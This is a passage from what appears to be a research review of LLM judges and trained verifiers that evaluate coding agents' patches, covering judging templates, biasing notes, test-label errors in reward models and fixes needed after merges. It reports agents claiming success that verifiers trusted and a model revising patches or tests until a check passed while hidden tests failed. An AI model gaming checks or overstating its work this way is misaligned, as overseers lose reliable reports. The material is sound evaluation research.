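Tools alone did nothing for Opus 4.5 and only a little for Sonnet 4.5. The larger gain came from a template that the judge had to complete before answering:

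1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each test, follow the code and say whether it would pass with each patch, and why.
3. Name a test on which the patches get different results, or explain why there isn't one.
4. Draw the conclusion from those findings.

A Django example shows why following the code matters. The task was to print the last two digits of a year correctly for years before 1000. With `year` standing for the year's number, two agents computed the digits like this:

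```python
format(year, "04d")[-2:]     # first patch
'%02d' % (year % 100)        # second patch
```

Both patches appear to turn the year 476 into `76`. Without the template, the judge treated `format` as Python's built-in function and called the patches equivalent. But the same file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes. The template made the judge look up the function, and it found the error.

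Li's judges would have had little chance of catching a fault like this. The definition is elsewhere in the file, so a judge that is given only the patch has to remember Django's source code or guess.

### Why the results are so far apart

Ugare and Chandra report accuracy, while Li reports error rates. Half of Ugare and Chandra's patches had passed the tests, so their accuracy gives equal weight to both kinds of error. On a similarly balanced set, Li's median error rates would give accuracies of 60% to 69%, well below the 80% and 86% that the Claude models achieved in a single call.

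Ugare and Chandra don't report how many of their judges' errors were false acceptances. But with a single call per patch, Opus 4.5 was 86% accurate and made 28 errors, so it accepted at most 28 of the 100 failed patches. Even a 28% false acceptance rate would be far lower than the 66% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The choice of agent doesn't explain the gap. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro is one of the stronger agents on the leaderboard, so its failures should be harder than average to spot if Li's pattern holds. The judges' age doesn't explain the gap either, since GPT-6 Sol is newer than both Claude models.

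Access to the reference fix probably explains much of the difference. Ugare and Chandra also tried a simple program that only measures how similar a patch's text is to the fix's. It classified 73% of the 200 patches correctly. They chose its cut-off using the same patches, which inflates the score, but it is still higher than any of Li's judges would score on a balanced set.

The tests should help too, though the direct evidence is weaker. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3 Opus read one test at a time and predicted whether a patch would pass it. Its predictions were 84.8% accurate, but about 85% of the tests passed, so always predicting a pass would have done as well. It identified only about a tenth of the failing tests. The researchers report an F1 score of 82.1% when these predictions were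 combined into a verdict on each patch, at least 39% higher than for judges that saw the reference fix or read all the tests at once. It is hard to see how a judge that misses so many failing tests could do so well on whole patches, so it remains unclear how much the tests contribute.

Results also depend on which patches are selected. Ugare and Chandra built a harder set of 170 pairs of patches by different agents, including similar-looking pairs in which only one patch passed the tests. Opus 4.5 with tools and free-form reasoning scored 78.2% on these, compared with 87.0% on the 200 patches. The score may have dropped partly because neither patch in these pairs was the reference fix.

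On the harder set, the template raised accuracy to 88.8%, but it did little to catch more of the failures. The published percentages imply that 100 of the pairs had the same test results and 70 had different ones:

| Pairs | Correct with free-form reasoning | Correct with the template |
|---|---|---|
| Same test results (100) | 78 | 93 |
| Different test results (70) | 55 | 58 |

Of the 18 extra correct answers, 15 came from the judge no longer claiming a difference where none existed. It still missed 12 of the 70 real differences, usually because it hadn't followed all the relevant code or had overlooked part of a test. It also took nearly three times as many steps. More effort made the judge more accurate overall, but on the hard cases it mainly reduced false alarms.

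Other ways of putting more effort into judging have brought modest gains. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model compare patches repeatedly against several criteria. Each time, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of taking only the most likely score. When the judge chose among three patches for each issue on SWE-bench Verified, 78.2% of its choices passed the tests. Choosing at random would have given 76.1% and a perfect judge 84.4%, so the model achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

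Ugare and Chandra's results are most relevant to training, where the reference fix and tests already exist and the aim is to avoid running the tests. A developer with an agent's patch for an open bug has no reference fix or tests for that bug. That situation is closer to Li's setup, although a developer could let the judge read the repository and run the code.

A high score in Ugare and Chandra's study also doesn't mean the judge would catch a wrong patch that passes the tests. Their template limits the judge to edge cases that the existing tests exercise. By this standard, CodeStory's faulty SymPy patch is equivalent to the developers' fix because both pass the same tests. A judge that rejected the patch for accepting imaginary coordinates would be marked wrong.

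## Whether judges repeat the tests' mistakes

A judge told that a patch passed its tests may rely too much on that result and check the code less carefully. Hiding the result would prevent this, but the judge might still miss the same cases that the developers overlooked when they wrote the tests.

### When a passing result should count

A passing result is real evidence, so it should make a judge somewhat more willing to accept a patch. Suppose a judge has read a patch and thinks it equally likely to be right or wrong. If the tests pass 95% of right patches and 30% of wrong ones, then learning that this patch passed should raise the probability that it is right to

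0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76

If the patch is wrong despite passing the tests, the judge will probably accept it, even though it reasoned correctly from the evidence it had. It is more worrying when a judge finds a specific fault and then drops the objection because the tests passed. In the page-count example, a judge might find that Patch A loses the last of 21 items. The tests used 20 and 27 items, so passing them is no reason to drop that objection.

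Giving a judge the test results can also prevent mistakes. The Google judge built by Shi and colleagues reported compilation errors in five patches that had passed the tests, and it might not have done so if it had been given the results.

The judge in SecProbe, the benchmark of security repairs, sees the test results along with each patch, and METR told its human reviewers that the patches had passed. There is no matching set of reviews without the test results in either case, so the effect of knowing them is unclear.

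### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study that shows, hides or falsifies test results in a judge's prompt, using repository patches with human labels. The experiment would be fairly simple to run. It needs passing patches that people have already labelled right or wrong. The same judge would review each patch in separate sessions and in random order, with only the statement about the tests changing:

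| Statement in the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows how the judge rates the patch from the code alone |
| "All tests passed" (true) | Shows whether the result makes the judge accept more wrong patches, and whether it accepts more right ones too |
| "Some tests failed" (false) | Shows how much weight the judge gives the result when the code is the same |
| A true but irrelevant fact, such as the number of test files | Shows whether any mention of tests changes the verdict |

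The experiment needs both right and wrong patches. If showing the judge a passing test result raises acceptance by 10 percentage points for both, the judge has become more lenient but still separates them about as well. If acceptance rises by 10 points for wrong patches and only 2 for right ones, the judge has become worse at telling them apart. The judge's written reasons would also show whether it stops mentioning faults that it found without the result.

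The wording of the judges' task also matters. The judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* had to decide, among other things, whether a patch would pass the repository's tests for the issue. A passing test result gives such a judge part of the answer. A fair experiment would have judges decide only whether the patch does what the issue requires without breaking anything else.

It would also need many wrong patches, because judges are inconsistent. The judges in that preprint changed about one verdict in ten when given the same prompt again. Suppose a judge shown a passing result switches from rejection to acceptance on 15% of wrong patches and from acceptance to rejection on 5%. It would take about 150 wrong patches to have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point rise in acceptance at the usual 5% significance level.

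Google's labelled set has only 71 invalid patches. METR's maintainers rejected about 160 passing patches, many of them for code quality. METR's set is therefore about large enough to test whether a passing result makes a judge accept patches that a maintainer wouldn't merge, but it is probably too small to test whether a passing result makes a judge accept patches that don't work.

### Labels attached to code

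Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how judges respond to other claims about code. They showed a judge two answers to the same programming problem and asked which was better, sometimes adding a short note in favour of the first answer without changing the code. One note said the first answer followed a standard expert handbook and called the second "non-canonical". Another called the first a refined version, edited for clarity and correctness, and the second an unrefined draft.

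The answers came from CodeJudgeBench, a set of 5,352 pairs, each with one good answer and one bad one. In the 2,409 code-repair pairs, both answers are attempts to fix the same faulty program, but only one passed the unit tests. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a GPT model.

A judge that ignored the notes would be equally accurate with and without them. A judge that believed them would do better when the right answer came first and worse when it came second. On the repair pairs, the two open models mostly did the latter:

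| Note favouring the first answer | Qwen3-4B, right answer first | Qwen3-4B, right answer second | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right answer first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 49.3% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 79.2% | 73.4% | 82.8% | 26.5% |
| Refined version | 84.0% | 67.5% | 87.7% | 20.0% |
| Confident tone | 83.6% | 73.8% | 93.0% | 12.7% |
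| Preferred by 90% of developers | 69.8% | 84.3% | 65.7% | 46.1% |

These figures imply that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer 59% of the time without a note, 78% with the handbook note and 90% with the note about a confident tone. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 47% without a note to at most 58% with one. Its accuracy, averaged over both orders, was 77% without a note and between 76% and 79% with one, so the notes barely affected its ability to tell good code from bad. However, a general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs, so the Qwen3-4B results may be less reliable than they look.

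A favourable note can also make a judge less likely to choose the answer it favours. In the last row, Qwen3-4B chose the first answer less often when given a note that 90% of developers preferred that answer's style.

To save money, Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT model only with the right answer first. The handbook note raised the model's accuracy on repairs from 82.9% to 87.7%, and the "refined" note raised it to 92.5%. Because the notes always favoured the right answer, these gains don't show that the model judged the code better. When the model had to choose between two unit tests instead, the handbook note lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 69.3%.

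These results make it plausible that a statement about tests would also affect verdicts, but they can't show by how much. A judge should ignore an empty claim about a handbook but give some weight to a test result. The judges also chose between two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one, and none of the wrong repairs in the set had passed its tests.

### Agents' own accounts of their work

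When a coding agent finishes, it usually writes a message describing what it did. Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* includes a randomised test of whether these messages make judges more lenient. The test used 2,100 patches by 21 configurations of mini-SWE-agent on 100 issues. Each judge reviewed each patch three times: once with no message, once with the agent's own message about the patch, and once with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The unrelated message was included to check whether extra text alone makes a difference.

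Li had predicted that the agent's own message would make judges accept more patches that had failed the tests. On average it had no detectable effect:

| Judge | Change in acceptance of failed patches (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | −1.8 to +3.5 |

Each judge's acceptance of passing patches also changed by less than half a point. The unrelated message made no detectable difference either. Each judge saw about 820 failed patches, enough to conclude that a large average effect is unlikely.

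Agents may still differ in ways the average doesn't show. Gemini's acceptance of failed patches fell by 20 points for one agent and rose by 11 for another. But each agent had only a few dozen failed patches, and this was one of several comparisons, so the difference may well be due to chance.

It is risky to conclude from Li's result that judges would ignore a real test log. Li doesn't report how many of the agents' messages claimed that their tests passed, and a judge has more reason to discount an agent's account of its own work than the output of a test run.

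*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system that shows judges real results from generated tests that failed when run on a proposed code change. The judges receive the test, the failure message, the change and an inferred description of the change's purpose. They decide whether the failure reveals unexpected behaviour or is a false alarm. In an evaluation on 600 failures, more than 98% of those the judges most confidently called false alarms were false alarms.

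So judges can overrule a failing test, although the 98% would be less impressive if most of the 600 were false alarms. Doubting a pass is probably harder, because a failure message points the judge to specific behaviour it can check against the code, while a pass gives no hint of where an untested fault might be.

### When the judge sees no result

If a judge's mistakes were unrelated to the tests' mistakes, it would accept wrong patches at the same rate whether they passed or failed the tests. Suppose 20 of 100 passing patches are wrong. A judge that accepts 30% of the wrong patches in both groups would miss 6 of the 20. A judge that accepts 30% of the wrong patches that fail but 60% of those that pass would miss 12.

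Judges probably miss some of the same mistakes that tests miss. A judge reads the same issue as the developers did, so it is likely to concentrate on the same cases. For example, a judge reading a bug report about 20 items would more naturally check exact multiples of the page size than 21. Wrong patches that pass the tests also tend to be subtler, so a judge could miss many of them even if the tests had no influence on it.

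The judge in Google's study didn't repeat most of the tests' mistakes. It rejected 49 of the 71 invalid patches that had passed the tests, without seeing the results. But it had a corrected rubric describing what to look for. The study also has no human-labelled patches that failed the tests, so it can't show whether the judge did worse on wrong patches that passed than on those that failed.

A judge can't detect some faults because its prompt leaves out the necessary information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) studied this with summaries, answers to questions and other text. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give the cost. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge was also given the passages, it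 pointed out that one of them included a price range.

Kumar and colleagues compared three judges on one collection of such errors. The most expensive judge costs at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source material and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source did much better than the best one without it.

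Code has the same problem. CodeStory's SymPy patch looks harmless unless the reader knows what SymPy's function for extracting imaginary parts returns when evaluation is off, and that information is elsewhere in the repository. Li's judges were given only the issue and the patch, so they would have had to guess unless they had memorized it. A more capable model may have memorized more of a well-known project like SymPy, but that would help little with a company's private code.

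However, giving a judge more material doesn't always help. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge gained precision when it saw the source article, but lost 82% of that gain when it also saw a correct reference summary. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. Patches are more like summaries because several different ones can be acceptable, so a judge that sees the developers' fix may treat harmless differences as faults. The uncorrected rubrics in Google's study seem to have had this effect.

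The comparison with code is only an analogy, because none of the paper's main examples involves software patches. The theory behind the paper also did not predict its results well. Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81, and only 32 met their threshold.

### Complaints about code that works

A judge that rejects a passing patch may have found a fault that the tests missed, or it may be wrong. Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that judges often reject correct code. They paired each of more than 700 short programming tasks with a correct solution and a buggy one. Without seeing any tests, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each solution met its written requirement.

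Jin and Chen compared three sets of instructions. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for corrected code if the answer was no. The more detailed instructions led to more misjudgements. Jin and Chen suggest that asking for an explanation can encourage the model to look for faults that aren't there.

One proposed remedy is to run both the original code and the model's corrected version on the benchmark's tests and some additional ones. If the two versions behave the same, the model's complaint has little support. This could remove many false complaints, but it can confirm a real fault only if one of the tests exposes it. If the additional tests miss the same cases as the benchmark's tests, a correct complaint could be discarded.

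The functions were small and self-contained, and reviewing a patch to a large repository is a different task. Still, the finding is a reason not to count every rejection of a passing patch as a success for the judge.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined why judges rejected code that had passed its tests. In 19% of these cases, the judge misunderstood a statement in the code. In others, the judge objected to code elements it couldn't see, such as parts of Java's standard library, or marked code down for reasons other than correctness. In a small minority of the rejections, the code was wrong and the tests had missed the error, which is direct evidence that a judge can catch errors that tests let through.

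False complaints can do further damage if an agent acts on them. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote text that had to meet certain constraints, then revised it using feedback from a judge that couldn't see those constraints. The share of constraints the text met fell from 84% to 70%, while telling the model to revise without feedback raised it to 87%. A coding agent could break a sound patch in the same way by revising it to satisfy a poorly informed judge, and weak tests might not reveal the damage.

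### Asking another model to settle disagreements

Li used another model, GPT-5.5, to check some cases where the judges and tests disagreed. Li gave this *adjudicator* the issue, the reference fix, the developers' changes to the tests, the names of the tests that had to pass, and the patch, but did not tell it whether the patch had passed or what the judges had decided.

For each of the 35 agents in the main study, Li sampled up to five passing patches that at least two of the three judges had rejected, and up to five failed patches that at least two had accepted. Li added up to two passing patches that every judge had accepted and up to two failed ones that every judge had rejected. This gave 489 patches in all:

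| Test result | Judges' verdicts | Patches | Adjudicator disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Most rejected | 175 | 86 (49.1%) |
| Passed | All accepted | 70 | 2 (2.9%) |
| Failed | Most accepted | 175 | 41 (23.4%) |
| Failed | All rejected | 69 | 2 (2.9%) |

The adjudicator found faulty patches at about 17 times the rate in the first row as in the second. If the judges had rejected passing patches for reasons unrelated to correctness, the two rates should have been about the same. This suggests that the judges catch some errors that the tests miss, and that a passing patch most judges reject deserves a closer look.

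The judges appear to be less reliable when they accept a patch that failed the tests. The adjudicator agreed with them on only 41 of those 175 patches, and it flagged 18 of the 41 as cases where the tests might require details that the issue didn't mention. Li estimated that, if the adjudicator's corrections were right, the average share of failed patches that the judges wrongly accepted would fall by only 2 to 4 percentage points (from 60.6% to 56.6% for GPT-5 mini). Overly strict tests therefore explain little of the judges' leniency, at least according to this adjudicator.

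The 86 cases in the first row may not all be bugs, because the adjudicator is also a language model and may share the judges' tendency to object to correct code. If both distrust an unusual but sound approach, the adjudicator will confirm the judges' mistake. It also had to consider whether a patch satisfied the intent of the developers' tests without knowing that the patch had passed them, so some of its objections may rest on wrongly predicting that a test would fail.

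The 2.9% in the second row is even less informative about shared errors. A patch like CodeStory's, with a fault that the tests don't cover, would count as correct if all three judges and the adjudicator overlooked the fault. The adjudicator would report the same 2 disputed patches out of 70 whether those were the only wrong ones or it had missed faults in another 10. Adding more models would help only if they noticed faults that the current ones miss.

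The adjudicator's extra information reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The reference fix might reveal that a patch has dropped a necessary check. But the list of tests draws the adjudicator's attention to the cases the developers thought of, which the judges and the tests were already most likely to handle correctly.

Running stronger tests on these patches would be a better check. SWE-ABS has already produced such tests for the issues in SWE-bench Verified. If a new test failed on one of the 86 disputed patches, a person could see whether the adjudicator's complaint was real. A failure on a patch in the second row might reveal an error that the original tests, all three judges and the adjudicator had missed. People would still need to read some of the patches in that row, because the new tests can miss errors too. A team that sends only disagreements to human reviewers would never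 check those patches.

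## Judges trained or rated on test results

Researchers prompt general-purpose models to judge patches, and they also train models specifically for the job. They usually take the training labels from test results, so they label a wrong patch as correct if it passes its tests.

Researchers call a judge trained this way a *verifier* or a *reward model*. They typically build one in four steps:

1. Run coding agents on many tasks that come with tests, often several times per task.
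2. Run the tests on each patch and label the attempt a success or a failure.
3. Train a language model to predict that label from the issue, the patch and usually the *trajectory*, the full record of what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and their output.
4. Use the predicted probability of success as a score.

A developer can then have an agent make several attempts at an issue and keep the one with the highest score. An AI company can also use the score as a reward when training an agent.

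### How label errors reach the verifier

Suppose the training set holds 1,000 patches of three kinds, and the verifier can tell the kinds apart by reading the code. With enough data, its score for each kind approaches the share of patches of that kind labeled "correct". The last two columns each contain 100 wrong patches labeled "correct".

| Kind of patch | Number | Score with true labels | Score with random errors | Score when the tests miss the edge case |
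|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaves the bug in place | 500 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Fixes the bug but mishandles an edge case | 100 | 0% | 17% | 100% |

Random errors spread over all 600 wrong patches, so about 17% of each kind of wrong patch is mislabeled. The verifier becomes less certain, and with little data it would sometimes rank patches in the wrong order. But it still scores correct patches well above wrong ones, and more data makes it more reliable. If the tests always miss the edge case, the verifier learns to treat that mistake as correct, and more labels from the same tests only reinforce the error.

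The verifier that has learned the mistake also gets a better rating when researchers use the same tests to rate it. If each verifier accepts every patch it scores above 50%, this one agrees with all 1,000 labels, while the one trained on random errors agrees with 900. But the verifier that learned the mistake is actually right about only 900 of the patches, and the other is right about all 1,000.

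Real training data is less uniform, because different projects' tests miss different things. If the tests caught the edge case in 40 of the 100 patches, the verifier's score for such patches would settle at 60% instead of 100%. The model also knows a good deal about code before this training starts. Overly strict tests could teach a verifier to reject sound but unusual fixes.

### SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym

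In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects that SWE-bench doesn't use. They trained a verifier on 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed attempts. Given a trajectory, the verifier outputs "yes" or "no", and its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both.

The agent passed the tests on 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one attempt per issue. With 16 attempts per issue, the attempt chosen by the verifier passed on 32.0%, and at least one attempt passed on 42.8%. The verifier therefore achieved about half the gain possible from perfect selection.

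The verifier did best when its training data included attempts by the agent it would be judging. With eight attempts per issue, a verifier trained on a mixture of that agent's attempts and attempts by Claude and GPT-4o reached 27%, while one trained only on the Claude and GPT-4o attempts levelled off at around 22%. A verifier may therefore need new training data whenever the agent changes.

Pan and colleagues validated each task by checking that the reference fix passed more tests than the original code did. This check removes tasks with broken tests, but it can't detect tests that also accept wrong patches.

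Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, built over 8,100 tasks directly from code changes in projects' histories. A model wrote the issue descriptions, and it also wrote tests where the developers had added none. Jain and colleagues then compared a verifier like SWE-Gym's with an agent trained to write tests, as ways of choosing among 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified.

| How they chose the patch | Issues on which it passed the benchmark's tests |
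|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Trained verifier | 42.8% |
| Generated tests and the project's existing tests | 43.7% |
| Both together | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The combined method first keeps the patches with the highest verifier scores. Of these, it keeps the ones that pass the most existing tests and ranks them by how many generated tests they pass, using the verifier's score to break ties. Ties are common because, on most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests could separate the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. The tests provide evidence from running the code, and the verifier can separate patches that the tests leave tied.

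Jain and colleagues also trained a verifier on patches alone, without trajectories. Its choices passed on 37.6% of issues, compared with 42.8% for the full verifier. When the full verifier wrongly accepted a failed attempt at a SymPy issue, the passages it gave most weight to were the agent's claims that it had reproduced the problem, covered the edge cases and found a fix that works. They conclude that verifiers can rely on an agent's stated thoughts instead of checking its patch.

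The first result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a trajectory also contains the output of any tests the agent ran, which a good reviewer would want to see. The second shows which passages the model attended to in selected examples, but doesn't prove that those passages caused the verdict. Li's randomised test in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found no detectable average effect of agents' closing messages on general-purpose judges. A trained verifier could still behave differently if confident messages often accompanied passing patches in its training data.

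### A verifier as a training reward

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on far more data, up to 100,000 attempts from several collections, including SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym. Using it to pick one of 32 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Verified raised the success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% for one Qwen model and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one.

Shum and colleagues say that tests taken from GitHub are often too specific or unrelated to the issue, yet they used such tests to label their own training data. They describe labelling each attempt by its FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which are meant to check whether the issue is fixed. If they ran only those tests, a patch that fixed the issue but broke something else would count as a success. Wang and colleagues found 22 SWE-bench patches that were definitely wrong, and 11 of them had broken unrelated behaviour.

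The main finding is that a verifier that chooses patches well can still be bad for training. Two early versions of the verifier improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training an agent with the first went smoothly, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, while training uses the score of every attempt. The second verifier often gave failed attempts high scores and successful ones low scores. It was also poorly *calibrated*, meaning its scores didn't match success rates. If only 60% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed, the agent receives too much reward for the other 40%.

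The most successful training run combined the verifier's score, which lies between 0 and 1, with the test result:

| Outcome of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 1 + score |
| Fails the tests | score |
| Agent doesn't finish | score − 0.5 |

The resulting agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. But the verifier can't overrule the tests, because under the formula a wrong patch that passes earns at least 1, even if the verifier scores it near zero, and a correct patch that fails an unfair test earns at most 1. The verifier can still steer the agent towards the better of two passing patches, which might help if the verifier has learned something about correctness that the tests don't measure.

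Training on the verifier's score alone led to faster progress at first but weaker results later. Shum and colleagues suggest that errors in its unverified scores were responsible. They measured all of this with test results, so the 3-point gain has the same limits as any other benchmark score.

### Rubrics in place of test labels

A verifier can check patches against a written list of requirements instead of learning from test labels. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, researchers at Scale AI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each repository and write such a list without seeing the reference fix or the hidden tests. GPT-5 then marked each item as met or unmet for each patch, and the patch's score was the weighted share of items it met.

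A small Qwen model made 16 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. Using the rubrics to choose among them gave a passing patch on 54.2% of issues, compared with 50.2% when GPT-5 was asked directly whether each patch was correct and 39.6% for random choice.

Some patches passed every test but scored badly on the rubric. In matplotlib-26291, saving a figure with a small inset plot crashed because the code that positions the inset received no renderer, the object that draws the figure. The agent's patch returned a box of zero size in that case. This stopped the crash but did not work out where the inset belongs.

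GPT-5 reviewed the rubric judgements for 100 issues and tagged each judgement as useful or not. For passing patches that scored below 0.7, it tagged 54% of the failed rubric items as useful, most often because they pointed to a missed root cause or edge case. That figure is a share of rubric items, and one patch can fail several, so it isn't the share of those patches that were wrong. GPT-5 had also done the original marking, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

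The closest thing to a human standard in that study is the developers' reference fixes, which maintainers had merged. These averaged 0.82 out of 1 on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, losing points partly because the rubrics were too specific about where to make the change.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a rubric of four human-written criteria to collect better examples for training an agent. The criteria cover how the agent works, such as whether it reproduces the bug and avoids pointless repetition. At each stage the agent proposes several ways to continue, and a model that can see the reference fix picks the one that best meets the criteria. The finished attempt enters the training set only if its patch passes the tests, so a wrong patch that passes can still get in.

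### What a better selection score means

*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, by Kwok and colleagues, uses a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that was not trained on the task. The method averages the scores the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge puts a 60% probability on a score of 5 and 40% on a score of 4, the attempt gets 4.6, whereas an ordinary judge would give it a 5.

The averaging mainly breaks ties. In one example from another benchmark, an ordinary judge rated two attempts to speed up a database query equally in 88 of 100 comparisons and rated the correct one higher in the other 12. Averaging over a 20-point scale removed the ties. It put the correct attempt first 77 times and the wrong one first 23 times, an error the ordinary judge never made.

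On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among patches from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Selection raised the pass rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, out of a possible 84.4%. But Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%, so selection produced passing patches for only seven more of the 500 issues.

The gain shows that the judge can predict test results somewhat better than chance, but not that the patches it chooses are more often correct. If two of three attempts pass and one of those two is wrong, choosing either of the two counts as a success. "Perfect" selection has the same limitation, since it means picking a passing patch whenever there is one.

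A modest rise in the share of wrong patches among those chosen could cancel the gain. Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong. If that is the share before selection, the last column below shows how high it would have to be after selection for the number of correct patches to stay the same.

| Method | Passing before selection | Passing after selection | Wrong share that would cancel the gain |
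|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | 76.1% | 78.2% | 13% |
| Shum and colleagues, stronger model | 67.0% | 74.6% | 20% |
| Shum and colleagues, weaker model | 51.6% | 62.0% | 26% |
| Jain and colleagues, combined method | 34.4% | 51.0% | 40% |
| Pan and colleagues | 20.6% | 32.0% | 43% |

The larger gains probably reflect more correct patches, because selection alone seems unlikely to raise the share of wrong ones from 11% to 40%. The small gain at the top of the table could overstate or understate the real improvement. If the judge tends to choose the correct patch when two attempts pass, the real improvement is larger than the 2.1 points the benchmark measures.

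A check against human verdicts would help settle this, but the main results of all these studies use tests as the standard. Kwok and colleagues report one comparison with human ratings, but those ratings were of robot videos. In that comparison, their scoring method reduced the average error from 1.11 to 0.72.

### Measured and inferred errors

Measurements support some of the links between weak tests and faulty verifiers. In Rajan's audit, a model judged 6.9% of the passing patches from SWE-smith to be wrong. SWE-RM's training also drew on SWE-smith, so this figure is a rough estimate of how many of its "correct" labels are mistaken, though SWE-RM may have used different attempts.

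An experiment by Ahmed and colleagues also shows directly what happens when a system optimises against an imperfect check. They took patches that had failed model-written tests and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise the patch or the test until the two agreed. This worked for 22 issues, but on 14 of them the revised patch failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the model couldn't see the generated tests and was told only whether they had passed, 8 of 14 apparent successes still failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Because the check was a set of generated tests, the experiment doesn't show how a trained verifier would behave.

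The claim that verifiers learn to accept the mistakes their training tests miss is an inference from how the training works, as the example with 1,000 patches illustrates. None of these studies isolates the effect or shows how much of it remains when a verifier learns from many projects with different gaps in their tests.

Researchers could measure the effect of label errors by training two verifiers on the same attempts, one with the original labels and one with labels corrected by stronger tests and human review. Both would then judge patches that had passed the tests and been labelled by people, from projects neither verifier had seen. If the verifier trained on the original labels accepted more of the wrong patches but no more of the right ones, the label errors would be the likely cause.

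## Fixes needed after agent patches are merged

The verifier studies end once a patch is chosen, so they can't show how well it would have worked in use. After a patch merges in a working project, people run the code and find some of the faults that tests and reviewers missed. Researchers can count the fixes that follow, and companies with their own repair agents can count how many patches their engineers accept.

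A merge doesn't always mean a person has checked the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 58% of agent-written pull requests with a recorded review had reviews only from AI agents, though a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that lets low-risk changes written by bots into the codebase without human review.

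### Linking a fix to an earlier merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 merged human ones from the same popular GitHub repositories. The agents were OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. A later pull request, by an agent or a person, counted as a candidate fix if it met four conditions:

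- The project merged it within 30 days of the first one.
- The dataset classified it as a fix.
- It changed at least one of the same files.
- At least one shared file was more than routine, which excludes changelogs and generated files.

A file can contain two unrelated bugs, so two of the researchers read 50 candidate pairs of changes and decided whether the second change fixed a bug the first had introduced. They agreed on 45 pairs (kappa 0.77). Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the other 4,716 pairs. One of the researchers checked a new sample of 50 agent pairs and agreed with the model about as well as the two researchers had agreed with each other (kappa 0.78). Across that sample and another of 50 human pairs, 27 of the 30 fixes the model reported were real.

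This doesn't show that the model could review a new patch equally well. The model saw the title and description of the later change, which often identify the fault, and only had to decide whether the earlier change was responsible. A reviewer of a new patch has to find the fault first.

The check also gives little information about fixes the judge missed. The judge rejected more than 2,200 of the agent pairs, so if only 5% of those rejections were mistakes, it would have missed over 100 fixes, compared with the 263 in the final count. The rules also exclude fixes that came after 30 days or changed only other files. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat their rates as minimums.

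### Odds and probability

Of the 4,505 agent merges that the researchers could follow for a full 30 days, 22.9% had a candidate fix and 4.5% had a verified one. To compare agents with people, they used only merges from the period that both sets covered:

| | Merges | With a verified fix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,012 | 74 | 3.68% |
| People | 4,063 | 95 | 2.34% |

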